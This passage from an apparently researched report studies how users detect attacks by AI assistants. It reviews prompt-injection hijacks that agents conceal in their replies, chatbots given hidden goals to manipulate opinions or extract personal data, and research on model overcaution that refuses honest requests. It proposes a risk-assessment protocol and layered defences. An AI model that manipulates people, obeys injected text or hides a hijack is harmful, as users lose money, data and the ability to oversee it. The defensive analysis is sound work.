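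Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only relative to each person's usual rating. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer it takes to find a defect.

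A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed test, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and some tasks were much harder than others, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive. If it holds up, a user who has just noticed an assistant's mistake may become less careful again after its next good answer.

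*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how people supervise an AI agent on manipulative websites. The team built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause, and could skip a task to show they disagreed with its actions.

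Supervisors avoided some traps far more often than people working alone. Avoidance rose from 33.3% to 80.0% for harmful default settings and from 45.5% to 81.8% for trick questions. The paper says that supervision improved results on 14 of the 16 patterns, but its results show an improvement on ten, no change on four and a decline on two. The larger decline was for sites that misled people into registering, where avoidance fell from 40.0% to 25.0%. Each condition had only about 11 people per pattern, so one person could shift a rate by about nine points.

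The agent itself may account for much of this result. Without a supervisor, Operator already avoided most of the traps and stopped to ask the user about others, including the default settings and the trick question. The experiment compared people working alone with people supervising a fairly cautious agent, so it can't separate the effect of their supervision from that of the agent's own caution.

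People supervising an agent avoided more traps than when they worked alone, but they noticed fewer of them. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several said they had looked only at the item the agent chose. Others were busy working out why it had chosen that item, since the screen showed the agent's actions but often not its reasons. Many avoided a trap only because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This caution is useful, but it wouldn't help against an attack in which the agent's behaviour looks normal.

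### When the chatbot itself applies the pressure

Some attacks leave no faulty work for the user to find because the harm lies in what the assistant persuades them to believe, do or reveal. The persuasive sellers described earlier were tested only on simulated users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India discussed public policy, investments or health with Gemini 3 Pro.

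Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talked to the model for at least five exchanges, while a comparison group read cards that argued for one side. The model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour a riskier fund. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they didn't mention such tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

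Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and faced choices they believed had real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK). In the investment studies, they could stake extra money on their chosen strategy. In the health studies, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers later explained that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

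A second model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other. In the policy studies, both versions changed more opinions and won more petition signatures than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other despite the gap in manipulative cues.

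The instruction to manipulate did make a difference in some other comparisons. In the investment studies, it led more people to strengthen an opinion that already leaned the model's way, but did not significantly change how many switched sides or staked money. In the health studies, it led more people to switch sides. There, the version without the instruction strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did, and neither version significantly affected what people did. Manipulation can therefore work, but the number of cues doesn't reliably predict whether it will.

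Appeals to fear and guilt were linked to less success, while attacking other people or groups and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were linked to more. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for multiple comparisons. Fear may put people off, but the model may also have used such appeals when someone was already resisting, which would produce the same pattern.

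The comparison with cards also limits what the studies can show, because a conversation differs from a set of cards in many ways besides manipulation. For example, a chatbot answers questions and holds a person's attention. Measuring the harm from manipulation alone would have required a third chatbot that argued its case openly. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a rate measured in one country may not apply in another.

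Another experiment, *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), found that appeals to authority were the most effective of four tactics among 120 people. However, it relies on a composite score and reports two different correlations for the same relationship.

Getting people to reveal information seems to be easier. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2025) describes a study in which 502 people each talked to one of 12 chatbots. The researchers made the malicious ones just by writing instructions for freely available models, and anyone can do much the same with a custom GPT. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience of the chatbot, and could withdraw their data once they learned the study's real purpose.

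Each chatbot followed one of four approaches. Benign chatbots only chatted. Direct ones asked for personal details at every turn. A third type answered the user's request before asking for personal details. The fourth, called reciprocal, also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

In one study, more than 90% of people who talked to a malicious chatbot revealed personal information, compared with 24% of those who were instead offered a voluntary form in exchange for a more personalised chat. The comparison is rough, because the chatbot asked repeatedly, while people saw the form only once. People most often shared their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions or income. Participants had signed up for a paid university study, so they may have shared more than they would with a stranger's chatbot.

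The reciprocal chatbot, which took the social approach, collected more information than the benign one but significantly less than the other two malicious ones, so the paper's description of that approach in its abstract as the most effective needs some qualification. The reciprocal chatbot's advantage was that people trusted it about as much as the benign one and considered its questions just as relevant, whereas they found the direct one intrusive.

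Many people resisted the pushier chatbots by lying. Zhan and colleagues checked what some participants had told the chatbot against their Prolific records and confirmed that 40 had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the two pushier chatbots and only four to the reciprocal one. An attacker who wants accurate information may therefore do better with sympathy, even if it yields fewer details. People can evidently defend themselves when they notice prying, but a sympathetic conversation gives them less reason to suspect it.

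### Which traits make a difference

HAT-Lab has the most comparisons between different kinds of people, and the coding study adds a few. The HAT-Lab percentages in the table show the share of attacks each group noticed. The percentages other than those for technical skill average slightly over 8%, so they probably come from the static-disclaimer group.

| Trait | Li and colleagues (HAT-Lab) | Dissanayake and colleagues (silent defects) | What the evidence supports |
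|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 8.0%, against 8.9% for others | High whether people caught or missed the defect | No useful prediction |
| Frequent use of AI | 8.0%, against 10.3% for others | Use of agent tools made no difference | No clear effect |
| Technical skill | 6.8%, against 9.6% for others | Advanced programmers resolved 57.1%, beginners 16.7% | Conflicting |
| Master's degree or PhD | 4.6%, against 10.7% for others | Not reported | Possibly more susceptible |
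| Age 35 or over | 5.5%, against 9.4% for younger people | No comparison | Possibly more susceptible |
| Low trust in AI beforehand | 8.2%, against 8.3% for others | Not reported | Conflicting |
| Knows of problems with AI | 9.5%, against 5.0% for others | Not reported | Possibly less susceptible |

Li and colleagues put the most emphasis on their finding about technical skill, which they call the "expert's paradox". They suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of an agent's work and assume it is working honestly. This is plausible, but their data don't establish it. With the static disclaimer, professionals noticed about 14 of 207 attacks and everyone else noticed 33 of 342. The researchers report no significance test for the difference, and a simple one gives a p-value of about 0.24. Professionals also noticed a slightly smaller share of attacks with the other two warnings, but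 combining all three groups only lowers the p-value to about 0.17.

Even those calculations overstate the evidence, because they treat every task as independent. A few people reported something in more than one task, so the 909 tasks provide less information than the same number of independent ones would. The widest gap was in the task with the malicious software package, which none of the professionals and 8.1% of the others noticed. Those percentages are consistent with none of 22 people and three of 37. HAT-Lab does support the more modest warning that technical professionals showed no sign of being safer than anyone else.

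Skill clearly helped in the coding study, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. The two results are compatible, because finding an error in a program takes knowledge of programming, while noticing that a stranger has influenced an agent may depend more on whether someone thinks to ask. Experience of using agents didn't help in either study, so employers shouldn't assume that the employees who use agents most are the safest.

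Education has the strongest statistical result of the background traits (p = 0.003), but differences between the tasks may explain it. The medical and coding tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds, who may have had more degrees, and those tasks may have been harder. Ruling this out would require comparing people with and without advanced degrees on the same tasks.

The evidence for a difference between age groups is weaker. Its p-value is 0.03, but the researchers tested ten traits, and at that threshold one or two could easily look significant by chance. The sample was also young, with 70% of participants under 35 and only 20 people aged 55 or over, so it provides very little evidence about retired people, whom many security campaigns treat as the most vulnerable.

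One experiment did study older people, though with ordinary phishing emails rather than a compromised assistant. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link. The researchers describe them as compromised, but the links led only to a page explaining the study, so the experiment didn't measure how many would have entered a password or paid anything. One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment.

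The study had no younger comparison group and no phishing emails written by people, so the 11% rate doesn't establish that older people are more susceptible or that AI writes better phishing emails. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email and got up to three messages within a few days, which may have put them on guard. Some came from a seniors' computer club, whose members probably know more about computers than most people their age. Heiding and Lermen think the true rate could be higher.

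HAT-Lab's own findings on trust conflict. The 85 people who noticed at least one attack had started with slightly less trust in AI than the rest (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). Yet when the researchers divided participants into two groups by initial trust, both groups noticed attacks at almost the same rate. Splitting a five-point scale into two groups can hide a small difference in averages, and the comparisons may also cover different participants. Either way, people's stated trust in AI would be a poor predictor of whether they will notice an attack.

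Trust during the task looked far more important. People who said they had little trust in a particular result noticed 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for the rest. But participants gave that rating after the task, so noticing an attack, for example by finding a made-up citation, may have lowered their trust rather than low trust helping them notice it.

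## How to assess a user's vulnerability in a risk analysis

Noticing an attack is only part of what protects a person from losing money or data. Suppose two people believe a fake delivery notice. One has an assistant that can only read mail, and a card issuer that refunds stolen money. The other has an assistant that can send files and make payments, and has almost no savings. The second person stands to lose far more.

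### Exposure, susceptibility and capacity to recover

An assessor can divide a user's vulnerability into three parts. Exposure is how often the user or their assistant encounters hostile content, and what access the assistant has at the time. Susceptibility is the probability that the user fails to notice or resist an attack that has reached them. Capacity to recover is how well the user can detect, stop or reverse a loss, or get compensation for it.

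A user's exposure, ability to resist, and ability to recover all depend on the attack. EchoLeak gave the employee nothing to resist, so only exposure and recovery mattered. ClickFix works even on people who have connected no accounts, so a list of connected accounts is a poor measure of their exposure to it. A single score per person for all attacks would hide these differences.

| Part | Indicator | How to observe it |
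|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Accounts connected | The assistant's settings, including accounts the user connected long ago |
| Exposure | Untrusted content read | A count of outside emails, pages and files the assistant opens in a normal week |
| Exposure | Permission settings | A list of actions the assistant can take without asking |
| Susceptibility | Detection rate | The share of planted attacks the person stops in a realistic task |
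| Susceptibility | Checking habits | Whether the person opens the original email before acting on a summary |
| Capacity to recover | Savings at stake | The money a thief could reach, compared with what the person lives on |
| Capacity to recover | Reversible payments | The person's usual way of paying, and the refund rules and deadlines that apply |
| Capacity to recover | Help available | Whether someone could help the same day, and how long it takes to reach the bank |

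An assessor should observe a user's habits where possible, because people describe their own habits inaccurately. In Li and colleagues' HAT-Lab experiment, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI output. These participants noticed 8.3% of attacks, and the rest noticed 8.2%.

Detection appears under both susceptibility and recovery. To avoid counting it twice, an assessor needs a dividing line, and a practical one is the moment the money or data leaves. Detection that stops an attack before then belongs under susceptibility, and later detection belongs under recovery.

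### Estimating a year's loss

For prompt injection, a rough estimate of what a user can expect to lose in a year is:

expected loss = chance of at least one hijack × chance the user does not stop it × loss × share not recovered

The terms have these meanings:

- **Chance of at least one hijack:** the probability that, during the year, the assistant obeys at least one hostile item. A hostile item is an email, page or file that contains an attack and that the assistant actually reads.
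- **Chance the user does not stop it:** the probability that the user fails to step in before the damage happens.
- **Loss:** the average cost of a hijack that nobody stops, before any refund. Many hijacks will cost nothing, and the average has to include them.
- **Share not recovered:** the fraction of that cost that the user never gets back.

If each of n hostile items independently succeeds with probability p, the first term is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the repeated-attempt formula from earlier.

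Some losses have no sensible price. A person whose medical history reaches a stranger can't make it private again, and putting a dollar figure on that loss would make the estimate look more exact than it is. An assessor should list such losses separately, with the probability of each.

The estimate also needs to change for attacks that don't hijack an assistant. For a fake Claude download page, it leaves out the model's resistance to injection. The first term becomes the chance that the user encounters at least one such page in the year, and the second becomes the chance that the user installs what it offers.

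### Ten hostile items a year

Suppose an assistant reads ten hostile items in a year, and every user who notices an attack stops it. The table combines the lowest and highest attack success rates from the Gray Swan competition with two rates at which users noticed attacks in HAT-Lab, 8.6% with a static disclaimer and 25% with an interrupting alert.

| Success rate per item | Users who notice | At least one hijack | Unnoticed hijack |
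|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 25% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 8.5% | 8.6% | 58.9% | 54% |
| 8.5% | 25% | 58.9% | 44% |

For the first row, the chance that all ten items fail is 0.995^10, or 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance of at least one hijack. Since 91.4% of users don't notice, the chance of an unnoticed hijack is 4.9% × 91.4%, or about 4.5%.

Nearly tripling the share of people who notice the attack lowers this risk by only 18%, because the share who miss it falls from 91.4% to 75%. To halve the risk, about 54% of people would have to notice the attack. The choice of model matters much more in this example, since an unnoticed hijack is twelve times as likely with the weaker one.

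The least certain number is the ten hostile items a year. As the searches for real attacks showed, nobody knows how many an ordinary assistant reads. With the stronger model and a noticing rate of 8.6%, the chance of an unnoticed hijack is 0.5% for one item a year and 36% for 100. The sampling error in the noticing rate matters much less. The rate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5% to 11%, even if every task counts as independent, and across that range the chance for ten items varies only from 4.3% to 4.6%.

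The formula also counts at most one loss a year, which is close enough when hijacks are rare. At 8.5% per item, however, the expected number of hijacks is 0.85, well above the 58.9% chance of at least one, because some users suffer two or more. If each hijack causes a separate loss, the expected number is the better first term.

### Why test rates do not transfer directly

These figures are illustrative. They show how the parts combine, and nobody should quote them as the risk of using a particular assistant.

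The published success rates come from unusually well-informed attackers. Entrants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition even knew the arguments of the tool call they had to trigger, and their text always appeared at the end of the agent's conversation. But a criminal can practise in private and send only the attacks that work, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the published one.

The rate at which participants noticed attacks comes from a different experiment, with different attacks and an older model. Noticing an attack also doesn't necessarily stop it. In the email task, the information had already leaked by the time a participant could notice anything.

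Multiplying the 8.5% by the share of people who miss an attack also partly double-counts concealment, because the 8.5% consists mostly of hijacks that the agent's reply concealed. An analyst could start instead from the 16% of attempts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action. With ten items and the same noticing rate, the chance of an unnoticed hijack would then be about 75% instead of 54%. That is probably too high for this set of attacks, because the poorly hidden ones should be easier to notice. To find the right noticing rate, researchers would need to show people the same replies that the competition scored, and nobody has published that experiment.

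### Two users with the same odds

Two users who are equally likely to be attacked can differ in how much of their loss they can recover. Suppose Colin and Asha each have a 4.5% chance of an unnoticed hijack in a year, and each would lose $2,000 to theft if it happened. Colin pays by credit card, sees the charge the next morning and gets 90% back. Asha's money goes by bank transfer, and she finds out after the claim deadline and gets 10% back.

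| | Colin | Asha |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unnoticed hijack | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Amount stolen | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Amount never recovered | $200 | $1,800 |
| Expected loss per year | about $9 | about $80 |
| Savings before the theft | $20,000 | $2,500 |
| Share of savings lost | 1% | 72% |

Asha's expected loss is nine times Colin's, although a test of their assistants or their alertness would find no difference between them.

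Even an expected loss of $80 a year understates Asha's risk, because in about 21 years out of 22 she loses nothing, and in the other she loses most of what she has. A company that looks only at the average may conclude that her risk is too small to address, so an analysis should also report the chance of a loss the person couldn't absorb, such as more than a month's income.

### What existing schemes capture

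Security teams already have ways to rate attacks, and laws define some kinds of vulnerability. Each covers part of the estimate above, though none was designed to produce it.

Severity scores such as EchoLeak's 9.3 out of 10 generally come from CVSS, a standard for rating software flaws. Its current version, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), rates User Interaction as None, Passive or Active. None means the attack works without any action by a user. Passive means a user has to do something ordinary, such as visit an altered website. Active means the user has to take a specific, conscious step, such as accepting a prompt or dismissing a security warning. By these definitions, an injection that takes effect when someone asks for a summary looks passive, and one that requires the user to approve a command is active.

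Other things being equal, the score is highest when an attack requires no user action. This makes sense for comparing flaws, since an attack that needs a person can fail at one more point. But the metric records only whether someone has to act, not how likely they are to do it, so a request that nearly everyone approves gets the same value as one that nearly everyone refuses. ClickFix may not get a score, because the victim's computer is working as designed when it runs the command and there may be no software flaw to rate.

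CVSS also has an optional metric called Recovery, which describes whether a system can restore its services after an attack. A mail assistant that sends off a bank statement and then carries on working would look fully recovered, although its user cannot undo the disclosure. The metric doesn't change the score. FIRST also puts monetary losses outside the scope of CVSS and expects organisations to add such factors themselves.

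OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" among the ten main risks for AI agents (OWASP, 2025). In this type of attack, confident, polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. *OWASP ASI09*, a guide to the category by the security vendor PointGuard AI, gives fraud through an invoice assistant as an example. Security teams can use the category as a reminder to look for attacks on the person who approves an action, but an assessor still has to find out how often the approvers in a particular office are fooled.

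A separate project at OWASP does produce numbers. Version 0.8 of its scoring system for agents, from March 2026, starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, including the agent's autonomy, tools and memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. T reflects whether attackers are known to use the flaw, and is 0.97 if only a demonstration exists. M ranges from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

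All ten factors describe the agent rather than its user. Autonomy, for instance, gets a 0 if a human is always in the loop, whether or not that human reads what they approve. A flaw with a CVSS score of 7, in an agent whose factors add up to 5, scores 8.5 when T is 0.97 and M is 1. If the developer adds an approval step that removes a full point for autonomy, the score falls to 8.2, which is still "high". If the assessor also counts the step as partial protection, M becomes 0.83 and the score drops to 6.8, or "medium".

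Most of the drop therefore depends on whether the approval step should count as protection. OWASP reserves its best rating for protections validated under real operating conditions. A measured detection rate could provide that evidence, so the scheme can account for the user even though it doesn't mention one.

However, these scores can't go into the expected-loss formula. OWASP warns that its scores show priority, not quantity, and that averaging them produces a meaningless number. For example, a flaw that scores 9 isn't 50% more likely to cause a loss than one that scores 6.

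NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, is closer to the estimate. It treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, and recommends that organisations document both. It also recommends that tests involving people represent the relevant population. It has no formula for a user's vulnerability, so an organisation could follow it without measuring whether its users can recover a loss.

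The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a legal definition of vulnerability. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, on purpose or in effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another ban in the same article covers manipulative and deceptive techniques used on anyone. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

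Article 5 regulates those who sell, deploy or use AI systems, so it applies more naturally to a company whose chatbot pushes loans on people in debt than to a stranger who plants text in an email. Its condition of significant harm also makes it a poor guide to measurement. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller effects in their manipulation experiments, partly because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm and partly because small harms to many people can add up. They also treat an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, even if it fails, which a risk analysis that counts only financial losses would miss.

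| Scheme | Exposure | Susceptibility | Capacity to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | How an attacker reaches the system | Whether a user has to act | Services only, outside the score |
| OWASP's trust category | Not measured | Names over-trust as a threat | Not measured |
| OWASP's agent score | The agent's powers and memory | No factor for the user | No factor for the user |
| NIST's AI framework | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation |
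| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Not measured | Age, disability, social or economic situation | Partly, through significant harm |

### Vulnerable groups or vulnerable moments

Article 5 of the EU AI Act mostly reflects the older view of vulnerability, in which certain groups need protection because of who they are. The Act's recitals give people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people who may be vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. A rival view holds that anyone can become vulnerable when they are tired, frightened, new to a task or waiting for a flight. The choice between these views affects whom an assessor tests and what data they collect.

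The case for assessing vulnerability by group is strongest when considering how well a user could recover from an attack. A retired person can't easily earn back lost savings, and someone who depends on a carer to manage their account may be unable to call the bank alone. Unlike tiredness, these circumstances last for years. Groups are also practical, since a regulator can write a rule about age or disability and a court can apply it. Without groups, an average can hide serious harm. If 5% of a product's users are blind and half of them can't check where a link leads, the problem may barely show up in a survey of all users.

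HAT-Lab gives some support to a situational view of vulnerability. Li and colleagues conclude from it that how people think during a task matters more than who they are. Participants who thought the agent's output didn't match what they expected noticed 24.3% of attacks, compared with 6.9% for the others. Those who said they used their own judgement to question the agent noticed 19.6%, compared with about 11% for the rest (calculated from the published figures). The gap between younger and older participants was only about four percentage points.

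The data don't fully support that conclusion. Finding that an output doesn't match expectations is almost the same as noticing something odd, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. Stress, which seems a better example of a temporary situation, made almost no difference. Participants noticed 8.4% of attacks under low stress and 8.2% under high stress, though a paid 40-minute task may not be stressful enough to show an effect. The evidence on groups is also weak because few participants were older.

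Stigma is a good reason to be careful about labeling whole groups as vulnerable. Treating everyone over 65 as easy to fool insults the many who aren't, and may lead a company to withdraw useful features from older users. It could also make victims less willing to report a loss, which would reduce their chance of recovering it. Younger people who see warnings aimed at pensioners may decide that they aren't at risk themselves.

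Both approaches raise privacy concerns. Sorting people into groups requires data about health, income or disability. Detecting when a person is vulnerable may require something more intrusive, such as software that infers from their messages that they are grieving or confused. If attackers obtained a list of users who seem easy to deceive, they could use it to choose targets.

Group averages can hide the people at greatest risk. Suppose 90 people in a group of 100 have a 1% chance of a ruinous loss and the other ten have a 30% chance. The average is 3.9%, slightly lower than in a second group where everyone has a 4% chance. A policy that ranks groups by their averages would help the second group before the first, even though the ten people in the most danger are in the first.

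On balance, an assessor should use groups, such as older or disabled people, to decide whom to include in a study, but should estimate each person's risk from their own circumstances. Lasting circumstances, such as savings and access to help, should count most when judging how well someone could recover from an attack. A person's situation at the time plausibly helps predict how susceptible they are, but there is too little evidence to say how much it matters compared with age or disability. Neither group membership nor individual circumstances justify labeling someone as permanently vulnerable.

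### A protocol for an assessment

An organisation could carry out the following assessment for one product and one kind of attack, such as planted text in email.

1. **Fix the terms.** Write down the product, model version, permission settings, attack and period. State what counts as a hijack, as stopping one and as a loss. A new model or a changed default calls for a new estimate.

2. **Sample the people who use the product.** Start with a random sample of users, then recruit extra people from groups that it would barely include, such as users over 65, disabled users, people with little savings and those working in a second language. HAT-Lab accepted only fluent English speakers on a desktop or laptop whose previous work on the recruitment site had a 98% approval rate. Such rules improve data quality but exclude many of the people an assessor most needs to hear from. Let participants use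 their own phones if that is where they use the assistant, and weight the results so that the extra recruits don't distort the overall average.

3. **Measure exposure.** With participants' consent, count the outside items their assistants read over a month, and record which accounts and actions are available. Counts are enough for most purposes, so there is usually no need to keep the messages. To estimate how many items are hostile, scan a sample and have a person review what the scanner flags. Attacks in ordinary business language may escape both, so treat the result as a minimum.

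4. **Measure resistance.** Give participants a realistic task with a test account, and assign them at random to an honest assistant or a compromised one. The honest condition shows how often people raise false alarms. Record whether they stop the harmful action, and when, before asking any questions. Save all questions about attacks until after the last task, so that the first one doesn't give away the purpose of the rest.

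5. **Measure recovery with a drill.** Tell participants that an imaginary payment has left their account and that their assistant may have sent it. Time how long they take to find the transaction, disconnect the assistant and reach the right department at the bank, without placing a real claim. Ask about savings in broad bands, and check the refund rules that apply to their usual way of paying.

6. **Protect the participants.** Use test money and invented personal details, and have an ethics board review the plan. Akbulut and colleagues offer a useful model, since only bonus money was at stake and their debriefing included a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood it. Employers should receive group results only, since an employee's failure in a test could otherwise follow them into a performance review.

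7. **Calculate person by person.** Multiply the terms for each participant before averaging. Suppose one user has a 1% chance of losing $100 for good and another has a 9% chance of losing $900. Their expected losses are $1 and $81, an average of $41. Multiplying the average chance by the average loss gives only $25, because it ignores the fact that the likelier victim also has more to lose. One task can't reveal an individual's exact detection rate, so use the rate for people in similar conditions and give it a range.

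The sample size depends on the difference the assessor wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 8.6% and 25%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study needs about 80 people in each condition. Detecting the gap between HAT-Lab's older and younger participants would take about 700 in each group. Both figures assume one attack per person. If each participant does several tasks, the analysis has to account for repeated results from the same person.

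When a group is small, the report should give the count with a confidence interval and say that the sample was too small for a comparison. For example, if none of 20 older participants stops an attack, the report should give the count as "0 of 20" and not claim that older people never stop attacks. Even if 14% of older people would stop the attack, a sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in 20.

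Confidence intervals cover only sampling error, not uncertainty about whether the tasks were realistic or whether next year's attacks will resemble this year's. An assessor can show this uncertainty by giving each input a low, central and high value, then changing one input at a time. For the stronger model in the worked example, the estimated chance of an unnoticed hijack in a year ranges from 0.5% if the assistant reads one hostile item to 36% if it reads 100. Better data on how many hostile items the assistant reads would narrow this range far more than another study of whether users notice hijacks.

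## What protects users and who should carry the burden

Several defences may protect the user from the fake delivery notice. A filter may catch it, the model may not follow it, or the software may block the resulting action. The user may refuse to approve that action, and a bank may refund any money lost. Each defence reduces usefulness, and each can fail.

### Filtering content

A filter inspects an email or web page for signs of an attack. OpenAI runs AI monitors for this purpose alongside its models, partly because it can update them quickly when it discovers a new attack. Google also uses filters to protect Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office apps. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company reproduces each new attack, generates variants and retrains its filters on them. In urgent cases, staff can block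 a text pattern by changing a setting. Google also sanitises web addresses, which can stop an answer from carrying stolen data or a phishing link.

Filters that block attacks also remove some genuine mail. Suppose an assistant reads 1,000 emails, two of them hostile, and its filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of genuine emails. It will remove about ten genuine emails and probably both hostile ones. A more lenient filter would remove fewer genuine emails but let more attacks through.

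Filters miss attacks that look like routine text, as Meta's classifiers did with false claims of permission. They also miss text they can't decrypt, such as the encrypted block in the Grok attack.

### Training the model

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in outside content, which Google calls hardening. According to Gavish, hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini without making the model less efficient at routine work. He gives no figures for the reduction.

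Training protects users without requiring any effort from them, and it probably explains much of the improvement in recent models' scores. But training against familiar attacks doesn't necessarily teach a model what its user has allowed, as SecAlign's unauthorised replies showed. Training can also make a model so cautious that it refuses honest requests, which pushes users towards a less careful product.

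### Separating content from actions

A stricter approach keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind called CaMeL. If a user asks it to send the March invoice to their accountant, the model that plans the steps sees the user's request but not the contents of the invoice.

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, find the accountant's address, send the email.
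2. A second model, which has no tools, reads any outside text and extracts the values the program needs.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. It can therefore refuse to send the invoice to an address that came from a stranger's email.

The delivery notice can't add a step to this program, because the model that wrote the program never read the notice. On AgentDojo's simulated tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is modest, but it falls on the tasks people most want an agent for, such as dealing with whatever an email asks for, because the assistant can't plan those tasks before it reads the email.

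Separation doesn't guarantee a truthful answer either. If the second model summarises the notice, the user may still read that a parcel is waiting and pay the fee. Google uses a looser form of separation, with fixed policies on how Gemini may chain its tools.

### Limiting permissions

Limits on access reduce the damage from an attack when all earlier defenses have failed. In ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, a user can start a task in logged-out mode, so that an agent comparing hotels, for example, has no access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's models run code in a sandbox, an isolated space from which the code can't change the rest of the system.

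Lockdown Mode goes further. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced it in February 2026, along with labels for riskier features. The consultancy Gend's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode* reports that web browsing in that version used only saved copies of pages, and that Agent Mode and Deep Research were unavailable. Those two features are among the main reasons to use an agent.

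The setting is also optional. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* describes the setting's intended users as highly security-conscious, and they are probably the least likely to connect a mailbox and forget about it. People who have never heard of prompt injection get the default settings. The "Elevated Risk" labels reach more people, but they don't restrict access, and a static disclaimer had little effect in HAT-Lab.

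### Confirming consequential actions

OpenAI's agent asks for approval and has a Watch Mode that pauses it on sensitive sites when the user switches to another tab. Google also requires confirmation for some actions in Workspace.

A confirmation can stop an attack that has fooled the model, provided that it shows what is about to happen and the user reads it. In Checkmarx's demonstrations, the confirmation failed to show what was about to happen, and users stop reading confirmations that become routine. Designers can do more about the first problem. The application can write the confirmation itself, based on the action the assistant is about to take, so that the attacker's text can't describe the action. It can also put the recipient, amount and attachments at the top.

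European payment law already applies this principle. When a customer pays online, the bank must generally tie the security check to a specific amount and payee and show both to the customer, so a thief can't reuse the approval for another payment. Such a check is worth the interruption for a transfer to a new payee, but would be intolerable for every web page an agent opens.

### Undoing the harm

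Software can make some actions reversible. A mail assistant can leave replies as drafts or hold them for ten minutes, and it can move messages to the bin instead of deleting them. A bank can delay a first payment to a new recipient. These measures slow the user down, which matters when the message is urgent.

Reversing an action helps only if someone notices the attack in time, and a concealed attack may go unnoticed until the delay ends. A delay also doesn't help once data has leaked.

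### Adding the layers together

Several imperfect layers can protect users less than their separate failure rates suggest, because the same attack may defeat all of them. If a filter misses 20% of attacks, the model obeys 5% and the user fails to stop 90%, then only 0.9% succeed, provided the layers fail independently. But a polite email with a false claim of permission may get past all three because it looks like normal work. Rules about permissions and reversals add more protection than another detector because they don't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

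Neither company claims that its layered defenses solve the problem. OpenAI calls resistance to these attacks a "hard, open problem" for machine learning, and Gavish writes that indirect injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Some attacks will therefore reach users, and researchers have begun to test whether better warnings help.

### Two warning systems tested on people

Both systems below were built for chatbots that pressure their users. Neither study tested planted emails, so the results apply more to persuasion than to data theft.

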